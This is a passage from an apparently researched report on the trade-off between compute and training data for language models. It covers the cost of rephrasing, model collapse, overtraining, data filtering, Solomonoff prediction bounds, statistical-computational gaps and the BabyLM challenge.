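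Distillation also uses compute to train and run the teacher. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge et al., 2025) derives rules for dividing compute between training the teacher and training the student. Suppose the teacher has four times as many parameters as the student, and both train on the same number of tokens. Training the teacher takes four times the student's training compute, and running it over the text to obtain the probabilities takes another 1.3 times. The total, including the student's training, is 6.3 times the compute of training the student alone, or 2.3 times if the developer already has the teacher.

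### Counting the compute for generated text

Qin and colleagues leave the compute for rephrasing out of their totals because a developer can do that work separately from training. It still takes chips, and Roberts and colleagues count it. In the notation used here, their formula is

C = 6ND + 4N_rG

where N_r is the rewriter's parameter count and G is the number of rewritten tokens. The rewriter uses about two operations per parameter for each token it reads and two for each token it writes. Compared with a repeated token, a rewritten one therefore costs

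1 + (2/3)(N_r/N) times as much.

With a 1.7-billion-parameter rewriter, including the compute used to generate text brings the total to about 24 times the training compute for a 50-million-parameter model, but only 1.05 times for a 22-billion-parameter model. Leaving generation out matters most for small models, where Qin and colleagues found rephrasing most useful.

Suppose a developer plans a single pass over some text but then has only half of it. The table shows how much compute the developer would need, relative to the original plan, to reach the same loss with a model of the same size. The figures are calculated with Qin and colleagues' formula for the value of repeated and rephrased text.

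| Model and remaining text | Repetition | Rephrasing, generation left out | Rephrasing, generation counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50M parameters, 1 billion tokens | 1.02 | 1.01 | 12.7 |
| 600M parameters, 3 billion tokens | 1.04 | 1.05 | 2.1 |
| 600M parameters, 12 billion tokens | 1.08 | no amount is enough | no amount is enough |

Counting the compute spent on generating text raises the exchange rate, averaged over the cut, from 0.02 to 3.7 in the first row and from 0.07 to 1.1 in the second. Repeating the existing text gives the same loss for almost no extra compute, so rephrasing it makes sense here only if text is so scarce that repetition has reached its limit.

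Maini and colleagues point out that a developer can use the same rewrites for many models. If 20 training runs share them, the 12.7 in the first row falls to 1.6. But the table leaves out the compute used to train the rewriter, SmolLM2, which was about 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP, or 180,000 times the compute of the original plan in the first row.

Counting operations can also understate the chip time required. In the original rephrasing experiment, writing 85 billion tokens took about as many operations as training the 1.3-billion-parameter model on 300 billion tokens. But Maini and colleagues estimate 25,000 GPU-hours for the writing and 6,000 for the training. The training speed they report implies nearly 11,000 GPU-hours for training, but writing would still need more than twice as many. A model writes one token at a time, which often leaves much of a chip's arithmetic capacity idle.

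The 32 versions in the megadoc experiments also seem to take a lot of compute compared with methods that need no outside model. Writing their roughly 3.7 billion tokens took about 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, ten times the training compute of the regularized 300-million-parameter model. An ensemble of eight such models takes about 9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in total and reached a loss of 3.32, compared with 3.41 for simple rephrasing. Rephrasing does produce a single model, which takes less compute to run than an ensemble. Kim and colleagues also found that rephrasing adds to the benefit of an ensemble, so a developer with enough compute could use both.

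Training on rephrased text can still produce better task results when the compute used for rephrasing is counted. *RePro* (2025) tested this by giving a 1-billion-parameter model trained without rephrasing extra compute equal to the amount used for rewriting. That model made four passes over the best 28.8 billion tokens of a 72-billion-token pool. The model trained with rephrased text did better in all five categories of tasks.

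### Degradation from model output

Training on model output can also make a model worse. Shumailov and colleagues (2023) used the term "model collapse" for the decline that occurs when each model trains on text from the one before. Dohmatob and colleagues (2024) argued that a single round can do harm. In one of their experiments, generated text harmed a 124-million-parameter model trained on simple stories even when it made up as little as 1 per cent of the training data.

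Kang and colleagues reply that these theories describe simplified systems such as regression, and that the language experiments were small. In their own single-round experiments, rephrased text caused no such decline. Textbook-style chapters, written by a model from keywords or outlines, did raise the loss when used alone. Kang and colleagues interpret this as partial support for the collapse theories, but their results fit that interpretation poorly. The theories predict that any share of generated text will eventually do harm, whereas a mixture with one third textbook text started out worse than plain web text and overtook it after about 20 billion tokens.

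The evidence favours keeping real text in the training mixture. Maini and colleagues found that removing the original documents raised perplexity on many kinds of text, probably because rewrites lack the odd formatting and errors of real documents. The student models in the infinite-compute experiments also needed both real and generated text.

None of these experiments tests many rounds of generation at large scale. Such rounds are becoming harder to avoid because web pages increasingly contain model output. Roberts and colleagues took their natural text only from pages archived before 2023 to keep out most model output.

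## Experiments with fixed compute and more or better data

A developer short of text can use extra compute to get by with less. When compute is fixed by a budget or a cap and text is plentiful, more text helps only up to the compute-optimal amount. Better text can help beyond that point, because a developer can replace poor tokens with good ones without processing more tokens.

### More text at constant compute

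Training compute is about 6ND, so a developer who doubles the training tokens without extra compute has to halve the model. In the Chinchilla formula, the data term then falls and the size term rises. With m times the optimal number of tokens, the reducible loss compared with its lowest value is

(β m^α + α m^−β) / (α + β)

With the refitted exponents from *Chinchilla Scaling*, doubling the tokens at fixed compute raises the size term by 27 per cent and lowers the data term by 22 per cent. The two terms are nearly equal at the optimum, so the reducible loss rises by about 3 per cent. The table continues the calculation for 5.76 × 10²³ FLOP, the compute used to train Chinchilla. Its last column gives the share of that compute that a compute-optimal run would need to reach the same loss.

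| Training tokens | Parameters | Tokens per parameter | Rise in reducible loss | Compute needed at the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.33 trillion (optimal) | 72 billion | 18 | 0 | 100% |
| 2.7 trillion | 36 billion | 74 | 3% | 84% |
| 5.3 trillion | 18 billion | about 300 | 12% | 52% |
| 13.3 trillion | 7.2 billion | about 1,800 | 35% | 18% |

Using too little text raises the reducible loss about as much as using too much. In single-pass training, using half the optimal amount raises it by 3 per cent, and using a tenth raises it by 36 per cent.

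The percentages are the same at any level of compute, and experiments support this. Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, trained 104 models with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They wrote the loss in terms of compute and M, the number of tokens per parameter:

L = E + (aM^η + bM^−η) C^−η

Raising M changes the bracketed term but not the exponent η, so models trained on too much text improve with compute at the same rate as others while staying a fixed percentage behind. The formula, fitted to small runs, predicted the loss of a 1.4-billion-parameter model whose training on 900 billion tokens took 300 times as much compute as all those runs combined.

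The penalty for using ten times the optimal text is 28 per cent with the constants that Hoffmann and colleagues published and 42 per cent with those of Czech and colleagues. The true figure may be higher than both, because few of the runs behind these fits had more than 100 tokens per parameter. Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, trained 47 models with 10 to 10,000 tokens per parameter and found that formulas fitted only to ordinary ratios overstate the benefit of extra text at extreme ratios. Their fit to all the runs implies that going from 20 to 2,000 tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's compute raises the loss by about 0.12, twice as much as the refitted Chinchilla formula implies.

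Part of the problem may be that the Chinchilla formula has separate terms for model size and amount of training text. In tests reported in *Skaling* (2026), it usually extrapolated worse than a formula that couples the two. On one full set of runs, its error when extrapolating to more text was more than twice the other formula's.

### Why developers train past the optimum

Many developers accept this penalty on purpose because smaller models take less compute to run. Meta trained Llama 3 8B, which has 8 billion parameters, on 15 trillion tokens, which puts it close to the last row of the table. By the refitted formula, a 34-billion-parameter model trained on about 640 billion tokens would have reached the same loss with 18 per cent of the compute. But running a model takes about 2N operations per token, so the larger model would take four times as much compute to run. The smaller one makes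 up for its extra training compute after processing about 11 trillion tokens.

Sardana and colleagues worked out the best compromise. They minimised training compute and lifetime running compute together, at a fixed loss:

total compute = 6ND + 2N × (tokens processed in use)

In one of the paper's examples, a developer wants the quality of a compute-optimal 13-billion-parameter model and expects it to process 2 trillion tokens in use. Training a 7-billion-parameter model on more text instead reduces total compute for training and inference by 17 per cent, based on the published Chinchilla constants. With the refitted constants, the total falls by 28 per cent, although training takes 19 per cent more compute.

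The saving in money can be much larger than the reduction in compute. Sardana and colleagues assume that generating text uses only 1 per cent of a chip's arithmetic capacity, compared with 50 per cent in training. On that assumption, a compute-optimal 70-billion-parameter model that processes 2 trillion tokens uses 1.3 per cent more total compute than the minimum, but costs 36 per cent more than the cheapest option.

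Small models showed no sign of reaching a point where they stop learning. The loss of a 150-million-parameter model was still falling at 10,000 tokens per parameter, although each further improvement took far more text than the last.

Newer work strengthens the case for small models that answer the same question many times. In *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026) fixed both the training compute and the compute for answering each question, so smaller models got more attempts. On a test of predicting the last word of a passage, a model with 37 million parameters had about 27 attempts and found the right word 49.9 per cent of the time. The best compute-optimal model, with 455 million parameters, had about two attempts and found it 27.3 per cent of the time. A question counted as solved if any attempt was right, so the advantage holds only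 where someone can identify the right attempt. All the models had fewer than 1 billion parameters.

Springer and colleagues (2025) found that models trained heavily on text are harder to fine-tune (adapt with further training on a narrower task). In the repeated-attempts experiments, fine-tuning moved the best design back towards larger models trained on less text, though not all the way to the Chinchilla ratio.

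A developer who trains a model on more text than is compute-optimal could also reach the same loss with less training compute by training a larger model on less text, though the larger model would cost more to run. For a model like Llama 3 8B, the formula implies that training compute could be cut by about four fifths this way.

### What better text could save

If a model learns as much from one token of better text as from q ordinary tokens, a model of the same size can reach the same loss with 1/q as many tokens. Because compute is 6ND, it also needs only 1/q as much compute. Text that is twice as good therefore halves the compute needed, but doubling the amount of text beyond the optimum doesn't save any compute.

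At fixed compute, by the refitted Chinchilla formula, making each token worth two lowers the reducible loss by 12 per cent, while training on twice the optimal number of tokens raises it by 3 per cent. Making each token worth ten lowers the loss by 34 per cent, while training on ten times the optimal number raises it by 35 per cent.

*Scaling Laws Revisited* (2025) gives a theoretical basis for treating quality this way. It models poor data as a smaller "effective sample size". If a fraction η of the labels in a classification task are wrong at random, the effective sample size is (1 − 2η)² times the actual size. With one label in ten wrong, it is 64 per cent of the actual size. Web text has no labels of this kind, so experiments are needed to show whether the same rule describes filtering.

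### How filtering and rewriting change the fitted law

In the largest such experiment, Ardalani and colleagues trained more than 2,000 models on 23 datasets they built from the same web crawl. They made 14 of the datasets by filtering pages and nine by rewriting pages or mixing rewrites with the originals. The filters removed duplicates and offensive or badly formatted pages, or selected pages by sentence length or by how prominently other pages linked to them. For each dataset, they varied the model size and the amount of text, trained for a single pass, and fitted the Chinchilla formula to the losses.

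Filtering changed how the loss responds to model size and to the amount of data. In one comparison, removing offensive pages raised the size exponent α from 0.26 to 0.44 and lowered the data exponent β from 0.23 to 0.18. When β is small, the data term shrinks slowly as text is added, so a developer with more compute has to put most of it into extra tokens to keep the two terms in balance. The best model size grew with compute as C^0.48 for the starting text, but only as C^0.30 to C^0.34 for the filtered versions. With ten times the compute, the best plan for the starting text is therefore to use three times the parameters and 3.3 times the tokens, compared with about twice the parameters and five times the tokens for the filtered text.

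At the compute of the largest Llama 3.1 model, about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the best number of tokens per parameter differed between datasets by a factor of up to 182. This factor is mostly extrapolation, because the filtering experiments went up to only 8 billion parameters and 40 billion tokens. Even a run at both limits would use about 20,000 times less compute than the Llama model. A separate table of exponents in the same paper implies a smaller shift, from C^0.42 to between C^0.31 and C^0.41.

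Most of the fits also gave an implausibly low floor E. Ardalani and colleagues measured loss mainly on books, papers and other sources unlike the training text, and in 59 per cent of the pairings of training and test text the formula put E below 0.1, which would mean that a perfect model could predict almost every token. They report that the differences between filters persisted when they refitted the formula with a penalty that kept the floor at a reasonable level. The exponents therefore likely do shift, though how far they shift remains unclear.

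The rewriting experiments are easier to trust because they ran for up to 200 billion tokens and, in the comparison of question-and-answer text, the fitted loss floors were all between about 1.4 and 1.5. Training only on text rewritten as questions and answers raised the model-size exponent from 0.38 to 0.47 and lowered the data exponent from 0.32 to 0.29. Training on a mixture with one third rewritten text raised both exponents slightly and left the best division of compute between model size and data almost unchanged.

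Other researchers found a shift in the opposite direction. According to *Chinchilla Scaling*, Bi and colleagues (2024) concluded that better text calls for fewer tokens per parameter. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) likewise suggests that better text may favour spending more of any extra compute on model size. This should happen if a better token counts as several ordinary ones, because the developer then needs fewer tokens for a model of a given size. Nobody has reconciled this with the results for filtered text. "Quality" may cover changes that work differently, since removing garbled text makes each token more informative, while removing a whole category of pages also changes what the model learns about.

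### How much compute filtering saves

Ardalani and colleagues estimate that removing exact duplicates, which left 83 per cent of the text, reduced the compute needed by a factor of 100. Removing near-duplicates as well, using their loosest definition of a match, reduced it by a factor of 300.

These figures deserve little weight. They come from curves projected far beyond the experiments, on a chart that extends to 10³⁵ FLOP. The fitted floor also fell from 0.50 without deduplication to 0.05 with exact deduplication, which alone lowers the projected loss by 0.45 at every level of compute. That is almost three times the reducible loss of a Chinchilla-sized run, and there is no obvious reason why removing exact copies should make other people's books and papers so much more predictable. The estimates are also inconsistent. The paper states that the loosest setting needs a tenth of the compute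 that exact deduplication does, which would make the total saving a factor of 1,000 rather than 300.

Directly measured speed-ups are much smaller. DatologyAI measured 2.7 to 7.7 times, depending on the baseline. For a model of fixed size, these are also savings in training compute, but the figures exclude the compute used to rewrite the data, which produced part of the gain. This evidence makes a saving of several times over a weak baseline credible, but not a saving of hundreds of times.

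Not every sensible-looking filter helps. Ardalani and colleagues found that pages with many prominent links pointing to them made better training text than pages with few, but keeping only the well-linked pages did not beat keeping everything. Pages missing from the link ranking did better, probably because they were more recent.

### The best filter depends on the compute available

A strict filter leaves less text, so a developer with a lot of compute has to repeat what remains. Goyal, Maini and colleagues, in *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering*, measured this trade-off in models that learn to match images with captions. They compared training on 128 million image-caption pairs with training on only the best 10 per cent of them, as judged by a widely used filter.

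Filtering raised average accuracy on 18 tasks by 7.5 percentage points when the models saw 128 million examples during training. The advantage shrank with more training, and beyond about 450 million examples, when the filtered models had seen each pair more than 30 times, the unfiltered data gave better results. With another filter, keeping the top 10 to 20 per cent worked best for the shortest training runs and the top 40 per cent for the longest.

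To explain this, Goyal and colleagues describe each group of data by how quickly the error falls when the examples are new and by a half-life that sets how fast this benefit fades with repetition. Good data are worth more at first, but after enough repeats they are worth less than poor data the model has rarely seen. The exact number of repeats at which this happens may not carry over to language models, because the models in this study learn by comparing examples with one another. A dataset ten times as large therefore gives them about 100 times as many comparisons.

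The general argument also applies to language models, because they too gain less from each repeat, so a developer with little compute should filter more strictly than one with a lot. At Chinchilla's compute, a compute-optimal single pass uses 1.33 trillion tokens. If four passes over good text work nearly as well as one pass over fresh text, the developer needs only about 330 billion unique tokens and can choose them from a much larger stock. With a tenth of the compute, it needs only about a third as many unique tokens and can filter even more strictly.

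More raw text can therefore save compute, but only if the developer selects the best part instead of training on all of it. The saving depends on how much the text varies in quality and how accurately the filter separates good text from bad. Filtering of this kind requires a great deal of text. The full chain of filters used by Ardalani and colleagues started with about 3 trillion tokens and kept roughly 1 per cent.

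### More data or a third input

If better text were equivalent to more data, a single number would describe a dataset's quality. Cleaning the dataset would save the same proportion of compute for a small model as for a large one, and the ranking of two datasets would never change with scale. The exponents and the floor would stay the same too.

The experiments contradict most of this. Ardalani and colleagues found that the fitted curves for different datasets often cross, and that the datasets' ranking also depends on whether model size, text or compute is scarce. Some of the crossings may be artefacts of unstable fits, but Goyal and colleagues observed a reversal directly in their image experiments. They concluded that an effective dataset size alone could not describe mixtures of good and poor data, because the rate of learning also changes.

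A dataset's quality also depends on what the model is for. Ardalani and colleagues found only moderate agreement between different kinds of test text when they ranked the filtered datasets by any one constant of the fitted formula, with average correlations of 0.32 to 0.46. Noise in the fits probably lowers these correlations. But a dataset without computer code may be excellent for predicting encyclopedia articles and poor for predicting programs, so no single multiplier could be right for both.

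It is thus reasonable to count better text as more data for one filter, one test and a narrow range of model sizes. Over a wider range, it makes more sense to treat quality as a third input alongside compute and the amount of text. Like a better training recipe, better text lets a developer reach the same loss with less compute, but unlike a recipe, it is in limited supply. Once a developer has kept only the best hundredth of its text, becoming ten times as selective requires a filter that can still tell the good pages apart and ten times as much raw text to get the same amount of training data.

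## Mathematical limits on trading computation for data

Better training recipes have often lowered the calculated minimum amount of data needed for training. Some limits would remain under any recipe, either because the data do not contain the answer or because no feasible computation can extract it. Mathematicians have found such limits for simple learning problems, though not for language models.

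### Prediction with unlimited computation

The extreme case is Ray Solomonoff's predictor, which has unlimited computation. It considers every program that could be producing the data, where a program is anything that assigns probabilities to the next symbol. Each program starts with a weight of 2^(−K), where K is its length in bits, so simpler explanations count for more. The predictor takes a weighted average of the programs' predictions and shifts weight towards the programs that predict well.

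Suppose the data really come from a program whose shortest version has K bits. Solomonoff proved, as *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* recounts, that K limits the predictor's total squared error. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) gives the limit as

total expected error ≤ K ln 2 ≈ 0.69K

The total covers the whole sequence, however long it runs, so the errors must eventually die away.

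The average includes the true program with weight 2^(−K), so the predictor gives any text at least 2^(−K) times the probability that the true program gives it. Because loss is the negative logarithm of probability, the predictor's total loss exceeds the true program's by at most K ln 2. After U tokens, the average extra loss per token is at most 0.69K/U. The total squared error is never larger than the total extra loss.

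Suppose the shortest program for producing human text with the right probabilities is one gigabyte, or 8 × 10⁹ bits, a figure invented for illustration. The extra loss over all text would then be at most 5.5 × 10⁹. Spread over 35 billion tokens, that is 0.157 per token, which is the reducible loss of a compute-optimal run with Chinchilla's compute. By the refitted Chinchilla formula, a model of any size trained in a single pass would need at least 186 billion tokens to reach that loss. But nobody knows how long the program is, and it could be much longer than a gigabyte, because text is full of names, dates and other facts that do not follow from anything simpler.

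A counting argument gives a matching limit for every learner. If the data come from one of 2^K equally likely programs, each producing a different sequence, any learner's total loss averages at least K ln 2. More computation cannot lower this bound, because the learner can get the K bits that identify the program only from the data.

The bound has three limitations. First, nobody can run the predictor. According to *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, a program can approach the predictor's probabilities from below but cannot compute how close it is. Hutter's *Convergence and Error Bounds for Universal Prediction of Nonbinary Sequences* extends the scheme to smaller classes of programs, which can make it computable, but the guarantee then covers only data from a program in the chosen class.

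The length K also depends on the programming language. Switching languages changes K by at most the length of a translator between them, and researchers have not agreed on a standard language. The difference hardly matters over trillions of tokens, but over a few observations it could outweigh everything in the data.

Finally, the bound concerns predictions of the same stream of data. If two theories predict that stream equally well, the predictor can satisfy the bound without identifying which is true, even if the theories disagree about everything else.

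### How much three video frames could reveal

Yudkowsky (2008), in *That Alien Message*, used Solomonoff's predictor to argue that a sufficiently capable mind would need very little data. In his story, a much cleverer humanity receives a picture of about 4.2 million bits, roughly half a megabyte, through the flickering of the stars. The next picture arrives ten years later, and people use the time between pictures to work out most of the physics of the senders' universe. The senders think far more slowly, so they don't notice how much people have learned.

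Yudkowsky concluded that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame. He accepted that the amount of data limits what can be inferred, since one bit can be expected to rule out at most half of the remaining probability. But he argued that people who invoke this limit wrongly assume it is close to human performance. He was willing to bet, though not at extreme odds, that even a superintelligence would never come close to using its data efficiently.

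Four million bits are enough to single out one hypothesis among 2^(4,000,000), and physicists can write the basic laws of physics in far fewer bits. This arithmetic supports his claim only if the four million bits depend on the laws in question.

*Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023), a reply by a computational physicist, argues that it could not. Successive video frames of the fall are highly correlated, so once a mind has worked out that the apple is accelerating steadily, the two-thousandth frame adds almost nothing. The relevant effects are also too small to see. Two 100-gram apples half a metre apart attract each other with a force of about 3 × 10⁻¹² newtons, and a gentle breeze pushes on an apple billions of times harder. To measure such an attraction, Cavendish had to build a sensitive balance, use a 160-kilogram ball and shield everything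 from the wind.

The frames would also fit many other theories. The apple might be inside an accelerating spaceship, or the ground might pull on everything equally. To make the point, the physicist illustrated the post with a computer-generated apple and grass, made with software that contained neither Newton's gravity nor Einstein's.

A commenter replied that general relativity might be about as simple as Newton's theory to a mind that knew the mathematics well, so it could rank high before any evidence distinguished the two. This fairly defends Yudkowsky's literal claim that the mind would consider the hypothesis, but it does not help the mind learn that the hypothesis is true. Solomonoff's bound does not help either, because a predictor that treats the apple's acceleration as a constant of nature forecasts the next frame just as well.

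The exchange therefore partly supports both positions. Humans probably extract only a small part of what their data contain, and more thinking could extract much more, but it cannot recover a signal that the camera did not record. A language model's training text contains far more information than three frames, including the results of centuries of experiments, so more computation could extract more from it before reaching that limit.

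A learner can also do only a finite amount of computation. Testing every 300-bit program would mean running about 2 × 10⁹⁰ programs, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

### Predictors that come close to the ideal

A real system can at best approximate Solomonoff's predictor. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, asked how much of the guarantee survives. They considered a predictor whose total expected loss is within η bits of the ideal, averaged over all possible environments according to their weights. In an environment with a K-bit program, its total error can be of the order of

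K + η × 2^K

The second term grows exponentially, and Li and Teng proved that the worst case really is that bad in infinitely many environments.

The proof modifies the ideal predictor only after one opening string of symbols, which has a probability of, say, one in a billion. After that string, the modified predictor treats the next million binary symbols as coin tosses. This adds at most a thousandth of a bit to the predictor's expected total loss, because the string almost never occurs. But in an environment that always starts with the string and then follows a fixed pattern, the modified predictor's squared error is one half at each of those million steps, or 500,000 in total. The ideal predictor's total squared error in the same environment is at most 21 if the environment's program is about 30 bits long.

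Averaged over environments, the approximation adds an error only on the order of η, so a predictor can be excellent overall and useless in a rare field. Li and Teng suggest that this helps explain why language models do well on broad tests but can fail in unusual settings. They also see it as a reason to add real or synthetic data from important but rare fields, because giving an environment a thousand times the weight reduces its worst-case excess to a thousandth.

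The theorem describes what is possible, but Li and Teng did not measure how often it happens in trained models. Still, the theorem gives a mathematical reason why extra compute that restores the average loss may not restore an ability that depended on rare text, as with the pathogen data mentioned earlier.

### More data can shorten training

When a learner's computation is limited, extra data can replace some of it. Shalev-Shwartz and Srebro (2008) showed this for support vector machines, which separate two classes of examples with a boundary that is linear in the features they use.

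Suppose the developer will accept a certain amount of error above the best possible. Part of it comes from having a limited sample and shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, m. The rest comes from stopping training early. With more examples, the first part shrinks, so the developer can afford a larger second part and stop sooner. Each training step uses one example chosen at random, so a larger dataset does not make the steps slower. In simplified form, the training time needed is proportional to

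1 / (1 − √(m_min/m))²

where m_min is the number of examples at which sampling error alone uses up the whole allowance. The table shows what this formula implies.

| Examples, relative to the minimum | Computation, relative to unlimited data | Exchange rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.2 | 0.11 |
| 16 | 1.8 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 4 | 1 |
| 2 | 12 | 2.4 |
| 1.21 | 121 | 10 |
| 1 | unlimited | infinite |

The formulas fitted to language models have a similar shape, with an exchange rate that is near zero when data are plentiful and rises steeply close to the floor. The resemblance makes that shape more believable, since for support vector machines it follows from a proof and not from a choice of curve. The numbers do not carry over, because language-model training, unlike support vector machine training, is not guaranteed to approach a single best solution through gradual improvement.

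### Problems with enough data and too little computation

In some problems, a small dataset determines the answer but no feasible computation can find it. Researchers call this a statistical-computational gap. A developer can often close the gap with more data, which makes the answer easier to compute.

In sparse principal component analysis, for example, the task is to find k measurements, out of n, that tend to vary together. About k log n samples are enough in principle, but the known fast methods need about k². Ignoring constant factors, finding 100 measurements out of a million takes roughly 1,400 samples in principle and 10,000 with the fast methods. Berthet and Rigollet (2013) showed that a fast method that closed this gap would also solve cases of a graph problem that computer scientists believe to be hard.

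Edelman, Goel and colleagues (2023), in *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning*, studied a wider gap, using a problem called learning a sparse parity. The problem can be pictured as a light bulb connected to n switches, of which only k matter. Flipping any one of those k always turns the bulb on if it was off, or off if it was on. The learner sees random settings of all the switches, together with the state of the bulb, and has to find the k that matter.

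If six of 100 switches matter, there are about 1.2 billion possible sets of six. Each example can rule out half of the remaining sets, so about 30 examples are enough to identify the right one. But a learner that has identified five of the six switches still predicts no better than chance, so it can't detect partial progress and may have to try most of the 1.2 billion sets.

If the records contain no mistakes, a computer with a few more than 100 examples can solve the puzzle as a system of linear equations in about a million steps. About 70 extra examples therefore make the search unnecessary. If even a small fixed share of the records are wrong, that method fails, and researchers believe that no method does much better than trying the sets.

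For neural networks, Edelman and colleagues proved a limit that combines several resources. Gradient descent is the usual way to train a network, by repeatedly adjusting its parameters to reduce the loss. If the measured adjustments contain some noise, it can fail unless

N × T × m > ½ × δ × (number of possible sets)

Here N is the number of parameters, T the number of updates, m the number of examples and δ the chance of success. The condition leaves out logarithmic factors. A developer can meet it by using a larger network, training longer, adding examples or accepting a lower chance of success. If every update uses all the examples, N × T × m is proportional to training compute. The condition then sets a minimum amount of compute without fixing how many examples are needed.

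They also proved that a particular two-layer network can use more computation to learn from fewer examples. Each of its neurons starts out connected to s randomly chosen switches. When s is small, a neuron connected to all k of the right switches can identify them from fewer examples, but such neurons are rarer, so the network has to be wider. For k = 4, halving s cuts the number of examples the theorem requires by a factor of eight and multiplies the number of neurons by 16. Training compute therefore only doubles, which is an average exchange rate of one third over that cut.

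In about 200,000 training runs, Edelman and colleagues confirmed that wider networks succeed with fewer examples. When there was barely enough data, training took many more updates. Extra data occasionally worsened results, though not in very wide networks.

Networks whose internal features stay close to their random starting values cannot substitute computation for data in this way. They need on the order of n^k examples, however large they are and however long they train. That limit is specific to this way of learning, whereas any learner would need the 30-odd examples in the earlier puzzle.

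Parity puzzles are a deliberately extreme case. In most text, even a partly learned pattern helps prediction, so a model can improve gradually instead of searching blindly. Some text resembles the puzzles, such as an encrypted message whose key no feasible search could find. Nobody has measured how much of a language model's reducible loss comes from such patterns. Edelman and colleagues also found that wider networks tended to do better on real tabular data when examples were scarce, but they describe those tests as preliminary.

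### Repeated passes in linear regression

Linear regression, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of features, is simple enough for an exact analysis of repeated data. *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (Yan, Wen and colleagues, 2025) defines the effective reuse rate as how many times larger a dataset would have to be for one pass over it to match R passes over the original.

Their N is the number of fresh examples, written U here. Qin and colleagues describe the result as a dependence on model size, but the theorems concern dataset size.

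In the first case, the number of features is fixed and each varies by at least some minimum amount. When R is much smaller than log U, each extra pass is worth nearly as much as the same amount of fresh data. When R is much larger than log U, the reuse rate levels off at a constant multiple of log U, so going from a million examples to a billion would raise the ceiling by half.

The formulas for the remaining error explain the ceiling. With few passes, the error is proportional to log(RU)/(RU). With many, it approaches

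σ²d / (2U)

where d is the number of features and σ² measures the random noise in the answers. This is essentially the lowest error that any method can guarantee from U noisy examples, so repetition has extracted everything the data can offer. A single pass falls short of it by a factor that grows with log U, which is the gap that repetition closes.

In this first case, the gap exists because Yan and colleagues kept the learning rate constant throughout each run. If the rate declines during training, as it usually does for language models, a single pass comes within a constant factor of the limit, so repetition can multiply the value of the data by at most a constant, regardless of dataset size.

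The second case has no noise, but some features are much rarer than others, as with words in text. The ceiling on reuse grows as a power of the dataset size U. In one simulation, the theoretical exponent was 2/7 and the measured exponent was 0.279. With either exponent, making the dataset 1,000 times larger raises the ceiling about sevenfold.

Repetition helps the model finish learning features that it has seen too briefly. The error left after many passes matches the contribution of features that never appeared in the dataset. Because each feature's weight is independent of the others, no learner could infer the weights of the missing features. Facts in text may behave similarly when nothing else implies them, so this second case is the closer analogy to language.

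Yan and colleagues also trained a language model with 300 million parameters on datasets of 200 million to 2 billion tokens, for up to 100 epochs. They recorded the epoch at which the reuse rate fell to three quarters of the number of passes. Based on their fitted curve, this happened at about 5.2 epochs for 1 billion tokens, and the threshold rose with the logarithm of the dataset's size. This trend is consistent with Chai and Xiong's finding that repeated data keeps its value longer when there are more training tokens per parameter. Because Yan and colleagues kept the model size fixed, their experiment cannot separate the effect of a larger dataset from that of more tokens per parameter.

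### Choosing which data to collect

All these results assume the data arrive in a fixed or random order. In active learning, the learner chooses what to observe next and may need far less data. The standard example is finding a threshold.

Suppose a material cracks above some unknown temperature, and each test shows whether it cracks at one temperature. If someone else picks the temperatures at random, the learner needs about 1/ε tests to locate the threshold to within a fraction ε of the range, because two of the temperatures must happen to fall close together on either side of it. A learner that picks the temperatures itself can halve the remaining range each time by testing its middle, which takes about log₂(1/ε) tests.

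| Precision required | Random tests | Chosen tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | about 1,000 | 10 |
| 1 in 1 million | about 1 million | 20 |

Each test gives a yes or a no, so it supplies at most one bit. The chosen tests supply nearly a full bit each, while most random tests only confirm what earlier results established. Ten tests are close to the minimum for any learner, because distinguishing 1,000 possible positions takes about ten bits. Extra computation could not make the random tests as informative, because the data don't contain the results of tests that were not run. Choosing the next test takes almost no computation here.

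The gain depends on the problem. If the material cracks only within one narrow band of temperatures, a test outside the band doesn't show whether the band is hotter or colder, so the learner still needs about 1/ε tests. Noisy results can also remove much of the gain.

Ordinary language-model training is closer to the random case, because developers mostly use text that other people wrote for other purposes. Filtering lets them choose among existing documents but not ask new questions, and nobody has proved that it can produce a logarithmic rate for text. A system that can run experiments is in a better position because it can choose its tests. Cavendish's balance, for example, measured an attraction that wind would mask in any number of videos of falling apples.

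## Competitions and published training records

Two public contests come close to directly testing a data cap. Both fix the amount of training text and rank entrants by the quality of the models they train on it. Entrants choose their own methods, so the results show how well skilled people can do with a small amount of text.

### BabyLM

Children learn language from far fewer words than models do, hearing fewer than 100 million by the age of 13. The BabyLM Challenge therefore limits training text to 100 million words. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (Mueller, Ross and colleagues, 2024) describes a round with three tracks, which allowed 100 million words, 10 million words, and 100 million words plus unlimited images. Teams could assemble their own text and train for as long as they liked. They sent in 31 submissions with 64 models.

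The organisers averaged four language tests, covering grammar, dialogue, general understanding and basic knowledge of the world. One design, GPT-BERT, won both text tracks.

| Average score | 10 million words | 100 million words |
|---|---|---|
| Organisers' best baseline | 61.6 | 64.8 |
| Runner-up | 66.5 | 67.8 |
| GPT-BERT | 70.4 | 75.7 |

GPT-BERT, trained on 10 million words, beat every rival trained on 100 million. It learns from two copies of the text, predicting the next word in one, as ordinary models do, and filling in masked words in the other. Its designers found that about seven parts masking to one part next-word prediction worked well. Another team got good results by alternating the two tasks over 72 epochs. Xu and colleagues found that masking added little to an ordinary model, but they used it as a side task and measured loss on web text.

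The average combines very different scores on different skills. On the main grammar test, GPT-BERT trained on 100 million words scored 86.1, within 2.5 points of the human score. On world knowledge it scored 58.4, the highest of any entrant. Guessing gives 50, and most entrants scored close to that. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the training text may not contain the facts, or that current architectures learn grammar more easily than relations between things. The first explanation fits the mathematical results, in which no amount of computation recovers information missing from the data.

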